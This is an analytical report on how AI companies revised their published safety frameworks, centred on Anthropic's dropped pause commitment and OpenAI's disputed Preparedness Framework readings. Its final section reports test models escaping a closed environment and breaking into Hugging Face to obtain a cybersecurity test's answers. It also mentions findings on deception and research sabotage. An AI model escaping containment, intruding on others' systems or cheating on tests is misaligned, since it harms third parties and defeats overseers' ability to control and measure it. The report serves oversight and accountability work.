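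Meta's changelog plainly states the company's most striking change, which replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reach the "high" risk threshold. The practical difference may be smaller than these labels suggest, because under the older framework, Meta was also supposed to reduce such a model's risk to a moderate level. Under the new one, Meta can release the model if it has strong additional evidence that the safeguards would withstand attack and reduce the risk to that level. Meta also added 57 commitments, the most of any company.

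Meta had changed the earlier framework less openly. By late March 2025 it had replaced the version 1.1 file available in February with a different one that had the same version number. It had deleted words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones available. Zhu found nine replacements of this kind across seven companies, but nearly all the differences were minor, such as spelling corrections and repaired links. Only two altered passages were material, and both were in Meta's file.

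xAI's readers had to find every change themselves. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared two of its versions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the testing commitment, and it only "may" notify law enforcement. A later revision removed a numerical limit, under which a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK before xAI would deploy it. Zhu records that a general statement about acceptable risk took its place in June 2026.

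The order of events at xAI in 2025 looks particularly bad. Stelling and colleagues note that the February document contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds when xAI released it in July, and that the version published in August did not include the thresholds. This is what one would expect if a company were fitting its rules to a model it had already released, although the February document was a draft and xAI had not yet adopted its thresholds as final policy.

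Some revisions strengthen a framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced lower "tracked" capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, and raised the recommended security for models with dangerous biological, cyber or manipulative capabilities. Ten changes strengthened the framework and six weakened it. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, the update is an improvement overall, but its governance section is thin. The section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" without naming anyone who holds them.

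The same revision has the widest gap in Zhu's data between how a company reported strengthenings and how it reported weakenings. Google DeepMind listed six changes, all additions or improvements. By Zhu's strict measure, it announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. One easily missed change is that the company had promised the framework would be "updated at least once a year" and now promises that it will be "reviewed" that often.

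### How well the numbers hold up

The 75 percent figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 230 out of 479, or 48 percent. Meta's unusually long list of additions accounts for some of that drop, and without Meta the share is 55 percent.

Neither way of counting is obviously right. Some additions create new duties, while others may only record what a company already did. A simple count also gives deleting a promise to halt development the same weight as lengthening the gap between meetings. The data support the narrower conclusion that companies loosened most of the existing commitments they changed while also adding many new ones. A democratic government that weakened its courts and created several new agencies would be similarly hard to score.

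The rule for mixed changes matters less. Zhu flagged 54 changes that both weakened and strengthened a framework, and leaving them out lowers the weakening share from 75 to 70 percent. Even if all of them counted as strengthenings, the share would be about 58 percent.

The finding that companies are quieter about weakenings is less robust. On the lenient reading, companies did not announce 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But they only partly announced 37 percent of weakenings, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings, so readers were more likely to get a clear description of a strengthening than of a weakening.

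Even the strict result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test behind it (p = 0.022) treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one author and one announcement. Zhu rejects it as the main test for another comparison for this reason. The difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's comparison is based on only two strengthenings, and the gap in one of Anthropic's revisions is only two percentage points.

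Zhu designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the texts independently. Versions of Claude, an AI model whose maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the sample, did the first pass of coding and all the checks on it. The models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and which way it went, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a company had announced a change, two of the models scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor requires for even tentative conclusions.

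Most of those disagreements were about the line between announced and partly announced changes. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The direction of the changes and the strict rate therefore seem fairly reliable, but the lenient rate could change again if other people did the coding. The corrections mostly made the companies look better, and Zhu published every code and quotation, both of which count in Zhu's favour.

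The choice of revisions could also bias the results. The five omitted revisions, which Anthropic redlined, would all have a silent rate of zero, so the 64 percent describes only revisions without a redline. Including them might also have changed the balance between weakening and strengthening. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power over external reviewers, but Zhu traced another in full and found four weakenings and one addition, so it would be wrong to assume that the five were mostly improvements.

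Zhu's rates apply to people who read only the company's account of its changes. Someone who compares both versions can find every change, including the unannounced ones, but few people will compare two long documents line by line. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Some partly announced changes are also easy to find once a reader knows which section to open. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent. Nobody has measured the same thing for bank rules or privacy policies, so it is impossible to say whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

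None of these figures measures what companies do. Google DeepMind's staff may still use a doubling of progress as their working definition, and the unnamed governance bodies may be the same councils as before. A company can also fail to meet its commitments without changing the text. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

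### Two outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues rated the quality of the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The standard is demanding, and three of the six researchers helped write the earlier paper it comes from. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind each score.

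A single score cannot show erosion, but xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and their scores fell on several criteria. The researchers concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They added that a company might have found its original commitment poorly designed, or tightened its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

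Google DeepMind could already take competitors' models into account under version 2.0 of its framework, although this study treats that as new in version 3.0. Version 2.0 allowed the company to lower its recommended security levels on these grounds. Version 3.0 extended similar reasoning to release decisions, on the basis that releasing a model adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. That is still a significant loosening. The agreement between this study and the later count is not independent confirmation, because Zhu used several of the study's examples to calibrate the coding.

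For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and organised under 37 indicators. The Institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and reviewers complained of moving goalposts that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

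Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the panel members who made these judgements share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The panel also includes researchers whose work is less openly political, but the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers differed.

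Five of the nine companies completed the Institute's survey. Axios quoted only one company's response to the index, Mistral's. Mistral finished last and did not take part in the survey. It objected that the approach penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it is irrelevant to whether the four larger companies retreated from their pledges.

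The grades do not show a general collapse. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Between the winter and summer editions, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C and Meta's rose from D to D+, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same.

The frameworks' texts support the claim about pause pledges, but unevenly. Google DeepMind had never firmly promised to pause, and said only that its response "may involve" a hold. Meta's "Do not release" rule did not require the company to stop development. OpenAI added its exception for competitors, but its April 2025 framework still called for halting development at the "critical" level until safeguards were ready. Anthropic is the clearest case, because it had firmly committed to pausing unilaterally, then removed that commitment and told its readers so.

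## Was Anthropic's pause commitment eroded gradually or dropped openly?

Anthropic openly gave up its unilateral promise to pause in the fifth of nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published its reasons. That does not look like gradual erosion, but the company had already changed some of the conditions for a pause, and it has since revised the definition behind the weaker commitment that replaced the promise.

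In outline, a pause commitment works like this:

pause if (model reaches the threshold) and (safeguards fall short of the standard)

A company can weaken the promise by raising the threshold or lowering the standard, without changing any sentence about pausing. The table draws on Anthropic's changelogs and the passages Zhu compared.

| Version | Promise to pause | Thresholds and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
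| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | Detailed for the lower safety levels only |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interim measures allowed, but no training without adequate safeguards | One threshold downgraded, one added |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No listed change | New weapons threshold, but no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No listed change | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
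| 3.0, February 2026 | Unilateral pause removed, conditional delays added | Delays depend on a threshold for automated research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic may also consider pausing in other cases | Automated-research threshold redefined |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No listed change | No listed change |
| 3.3, May 2026 | No listed change | Threshold for novel weapons redefined |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No listed change | Automated-research threshold narrowed |

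### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic built its early policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood such models. In version 1.0, as Zhu quotes it, the company committed to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Read literally, "and/or" may have let Anthropic keep training models as long as it delayed their release.

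Zhu pairs that sentence with a passage in version 2.0 about a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready. Anthropic would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler to implement. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, and so classed the change as silent.

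The rest of the policy was firmer than the two passages, which on their own suggest that Anthropic had replaced its promise to stop with a promise to move quickly. Anthropic's changelog describes version 2.0 as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Zhu also quotes two clauses from version 2.2. Under one, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model still in pretraining, the first main stage of training, proved about as capable as one that required ASL-3 security. The other committed Anthropic to deleting model weights in some circumstances. Anthropic's changelogs for 2.1 and 2.2 don't list either clause as new, so version 2.0 very probably contained both.

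Version 2.0 loosened the promise without removing it. If Anthropic discovered a model's dangerous capability late, it could keep the model under temporary protections that two executives judged good enough. But Anthropic still could not train more models of that kind without meeting the full security standard.

The same revision changed what would trigger stricter safeguards. Version 1.0 automatically required a higher standard for a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. The company also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support such a precise figure. But it added a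 threshold for models that significantly speed up AI development. Its changelog listed all three changes.

In version 2.1, Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change affected the pause commitment, because a promise to stop until ASL-4 safeguards are ready means little until Anthropic has written down what ASL-4 requires, and it had now given itself more time to do that.

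Version 2.2 lowered a standard directly. The ASL-3 security standard had required Anthropic to defend against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign government. The revision exempted all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is plausible, though a single thief who published the weights could also give many people access to an unguarded model.

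The timing invites suspicion because version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic's security fell short of the older standard, the narrower one may have spared it a pause; otherwise, the edit made no practical difference. The public record does not show whether Anthropic met the older standard. However, the company published a redline of the change, which made it easy to find.

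### What version 3.0 removed, and why

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of the stronger safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also removed the clauses on pausing training and deleting weights.

Zhu fairly classes the removal as announced, but readers had to look beyond Anthropic's launch post to find it explained. The post refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments" without using the word "pause", and the argument about what happens when one developer pauses alone is in the policy's introduction. Anthropic has published a redline for every other revision since version 2.2, but not for this one, which is its largest.

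The company gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act together. Governments had moved slowly, and their attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth.
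- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The policy's higher levels might call for protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible".

Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic struggled to convince anyone else, but they are a weak argument against pausing, because a cautious rule is meant for cases where nobody can rule out the danger. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty. The third reason is stronger, because if a company cannot meet a standard at all, promising to pause until it does amounts to promising to leave the field.

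Anthropic mainly argued, though, that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be right, but it is convenient for a company that earns money by continuing, and outsiders cannot easily test it. Even if it is right, Anthropic could have loosened the rule less. An escape clause of the kind Karnofsky suggested would have kept pausing as the default, with an exception when a less careful competitor came close. Version 3.0 instead makes continuing the default and sets conditions for a delay.

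| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
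| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three but is not in the policy. It describes the kind of race that developers say they are in. The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, a lack of adequate safeguards was enough to stop training. Now somebody must first produce clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, and those companies keep much of it secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

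The two conditions that can require a delay cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the standard example of why a developer might need to pause, does not by itself make a model "highly capable". For that danger, Anthropic instead promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it had shown it could run at reasonable cost.

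### What Anthropic put in its place

The revision also created new duties. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports that estimate the danger remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic argues that other companies' models are just as risky, it must also describe the competition and what it has done to encourage regulation. It maintains a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it cannot reach it.

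The Roadmap has produced at least one checkable result. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to match or exceed outside hackers at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters by 1 January 2027. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and deadline in advance.

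External review is a stronger check because it involves people Anthropic does not employ. Version 3.0 required it only when a Risk Report covered highly capable models and omitted information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings unless the review is private. The first models under version 3.0 did not require a review, but Anthropic ran pilot reviews.

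A later review suggests that the arrangement can produce real disagreement. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the August report and other confidential data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

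The old pause clauses could block a decision, at least on paper, while most of the new duties can only expose one to outside scrutiny. That scrutiny may still be quite valuable, because an outside expert who reads the unredacted evidence and disagrees in public is harder to ignore than an ambiguous clause that only the company interprets. But METR could not stop Anthropic from using or training a model, and a reader who agreed with METR could not point to a rule that would stop it.

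### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The delay conditions apply only to highly capable models, so Anthropic's definition of that term, which it has revised twice, now largely determines when the company would delay, as the pause clauses once did.

In version 3.1, Anthropic said it would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" would also meet the threshold. This meant that AI capabilities improved at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and that automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic described its changes in 3.1 as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that this one had some substance.

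In version 3.4, Anthropic added a second comparison, which requires progress to also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company had seen before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic measures sustained progress over at least three generations of models. In its example, a combined ninefold yearly gain in computing power and efficiency would have to become 81-fold, because doubling the rate means fitting two years of ninefold growth into one.

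Suppose ninefold is also the fastest pace on record, but that progress without AI's help would now have slowed to fivefold. A 25-fold gain would count as double the expected rate under version 3.1, but not under version 3.4, which would require an 81-fold gain. Anthropic explained that total progress might stay steady if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement. That reason is coherent, but the change also means that AI could be doing far more of the research than before without meeting the threshold.

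The company also tightened the language on future acceleration. In 3.1, the trend only had to be one that "could lead" to greater acceleration, but in 3.4 this must seem "likely".

Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model had to give significant help towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the weapons need only cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that can't do this might still give a lot of help to the kind of team Anthropic has in mind.

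Anthropic also changed who can see the unredacted Risk Report. Version 3.0 required the company to share it with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. Anthropic also agreed to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version, which it was already doing.

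Version 3.1 added a provision that leans towards caution, allowing for a pause outside the listed situations. The current text says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. This only requires the company to consider a pause, and Anthropic could have paused without the provision. But it makes clear that the company gave up the obligation to pause but kept the option.

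*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold and then, in a filing on 10 November 2026, that it had met it. The company based the later claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the definition counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

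Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the July revision, so the revision did not make it unreachable. The narrower wording may have delayed that declaration. METR's doubts about the July models are consistent with a delay, but they do not establish that there was one.

### The pause of November 2026

Less than three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic was slowing down. It had several elements:

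- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).
- The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports.
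- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- After training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this period as experimental.

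The company wanted the delay so it would have time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, the work of making a model act on its developers' intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

Amodei called the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral", and the policy supports this. The November filing arguably satisfied half of the condition for a company in the lead, because Anthropic now expected highly capable models. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such models, but Amodei wrote, in a passage Lotz quotes, that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". On that view, the condition did not apply. The second delay condition would have required strong evidence that all such competitors could show their risks were contained, and Anthropic did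 not cite it. Leadership appears to have chosen the pause, in line with the sentence about strongly considering one.

The answer might have been different under version 2.2, which would have required Anthropic either to show that its safeguards were adequate for models that dramatically speed up AI research or to stop training. Whether Anthropic could have shown this would have depended on ASL-4 requirements that it had left largely undefined.

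The pause is good evidence that a company can slow down without a binding rule. It seems to have involved some sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Six weeks is also a meaningful delay if competitors are only months behind. But the company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss, so the pause is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if pausing were very expensive.

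Anthropic's leaders decided when to begin the pause, what they wanted it to accomplish and how much progress would be enough to resume training. This discretion let them act before a rigid rule would have required it. But it also means that if they restart training in January with security only slightly improved, nobody outside will be able to say they broke a commitment. Amodei wrote that the company hoped to formalise its first steps over time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October roadmap Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development. If these plans lead Anthropic to publish conditions for resuming training, they will restore some of what version 3.0 removed.

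Most critics thought the pause was too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible to make time for that. Amodei considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

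Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the strategy behind Anthropic's policy. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices pressure others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also pushes others to build dangerous systems faster, and that even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes does not. This inconsistency is roughly what one would expect of a company that has replaced a rule with judgement, though companies with rules can be inconsistent too.

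### How well the case fits the model

Version 3.0 meets several parts of the test for aggrandizement in a company. Anthropic's leaders used the policy's own amendment procedure to remove a written rule that could have stopped one of their decisions. This gave them more discretion, and the policy stayed in force under the same name. A change made openly can still be aggrandizement. Bermeo's definition relies on accepted procedures, not on secrecy, and Erdoğan put his largest expansion of presidential power to a national referendum.

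The aggrandizement model fits poorly in other ways. It requires a series of changes that weaken several checks, but Anthropic strengthened some of its checks in the same months, most clearly by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over external reviewers. The pause commitment also did not erode gradually. In May 2025 Anthropic still promised to stop training if its security fell short, and nine months later it had dropped that promise. The version 2.0 edit that Zhu highlights was real and poorly disclosed, but it did not end Anthropic's commitment to pause.

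The earlier changes could have made the pause commitment easier to drop by getting staff, directors and outside readers used to revisions that each came with a sensible explanation. The decision in version 2.1 not to define the next level's tests in advance could also have contributed more directly. If Anthropic had been required to spell out ASL-4 early, it would have had to confront sooner, and in public, the problem that it might never be able to comply. Instead, it had still not fully written the commitment's hardest requirements when it dropped the commitment in 2026.

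Both explanations are inferences from the order of events. The reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0, such as competition, slow governments and very demanding security requirements, would have applied just as much without the revisions in versions 2.0 to 2.2. Board minutes or participants' accounts might show whether anyone cited those revisions as a precedent. The public texts alone show that the loosening came before the break, but not that it helped cause it.

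Gradual change is easier to find after February 2026 than before it. The remaining promise to delay depends on a threshold whose definition the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose to change. Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet just as Anthropic's models were approaching it, which a critic could see as gradual erosion. But Anthropic published a redline and a reason for the change, and then announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold anyway.

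## Can a framework lose force while its wording stays the same?

OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the same text was in effect when its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the framework had lost force only by what the company did. OpenAI also interprets the framework itself. Chávez used the same power over Venezuela's laws, reinterpreting some and leaving others unenforced.

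Critics often call any apparent lapse a violation, but it helps to separate four things:

- In a breach, the company does something its framework forbids, or skips something it requires, on any reasonable reading.
- In a disputed reading, the company and its critics disagree about what the text requires.
- In an undeclared crossing, a model appears to have reached a threshold, but the company never declares it.
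- When a rule works, the company accepts that a model has reached a threshold, or may have, and takes a costly step as a result.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, and lists safeguards for each. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which are meant to stop a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

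The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered this clause and that OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the clause applies only to models that can also operate independently over long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The argument mattered legally because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

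OpenAI had already given its interpretation in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The table lists risks beside safeguards, and its passage on the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the safeguards exist to address that risk, they arguably matter only when a model has both capabilities.

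But the safeguard entry has no such condition, and two other parts of the framework fit the critics' reading better. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity clause would add little to that entry beyond the reference to internal deployment. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that staff can make in a safeguards report. OpenAI could therefore have argued in a report that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to cause severe harm, and asked its Safety Advisory Group to judge the evidence. Instead, it treated autonomy as a precondition for the report, so it did not have to make that case.

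The case would have been hard to make. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It had rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that capability, but it did not do the same for autonomy. OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre had seen the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

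OpenAI told Nolan that its substitute tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported its conclusion. It had also monitored its staff's use of such models for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring was not in real time, and OpenAI conceded that it would have been inadequate for a safeguards report on internal use. Apollo Research's tests found little covert deception but a strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains in ability may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability to cause harm. The argument that a model lacks autonomy is one such argument.

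Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same view. Gallagher writes from the Midas Project's side of the argument, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the argument began, when the text was new, took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggers the misalignment safeguards. The commentary is only modest support, since a brief summary can easily leave out a condition.

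The critics' reading fits the text better, but a reasonable person could connect the two columns as OpenAI did, so this was a disputed reading rather than a clear breach. The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI noticed the ambiguity when its first model reached the level where the clause mattered, and it chose the less demanding interpretation. It could have amended the framework before the release, as the Midas Project said it should have.

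### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. In its first account, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests for the purposes of the test. In a later technical report, OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as a research prototype it had never intended to release.

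Several outside experts thought that the models had reached the Critical level, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. A model can reach it in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

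Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models were at the Critical level on a plain reading of the framework. They had operated on their own over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several unknown flaws. Calvin agreed that the models appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

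Johnston also identified a possible defence under the first definition, which requires the flaws to cover "all severity levels". They might not have done so if none of them gave the models deep control of an operating system. The second definition has no such requirement, so OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the attack was not new. The reduced refusals would not help its case, because the framework calls for testing models with almost all safety refusals removed.

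A Critical rating requires a halt until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, the halt could end once OpenAI had written those standards, but another passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

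OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. When Nolan asked whether the models in the intrusion met the Critical standard, a spokesperson did not answer directly and promised a technical report after a review. In September, OpenAI named a different model, Astra, as its first at the Critical level, so it had not given the prototype that rating.

The prototype is therefore the clearest example of a model that may have crossed a threshold without the company declaring it, though the public evidence does not prove that OpenAI should have declared it. In tests, experts saw Astra gain full control of a hardened operating system, which is close to the evidence Johnston said might be necessary. OpenAI may have had consistent grounds for rating the models differently, but it did not compare them when it announced Astra's rating.

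The intrusion also reopened the February dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity, and Johnston argued that the models had now clearly shown long-range autonomy. If so, the misalignment clause could apply even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI might reply that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", or that it relied on other safeguards. The framework allows a company to limit a misaligned model through system design as well as monitoring. The closed test environment was such a safeguard, and it failed. The failure does not prove that OpenAI broke its rules, but it suggests that the company misjudged how much protection its models required.

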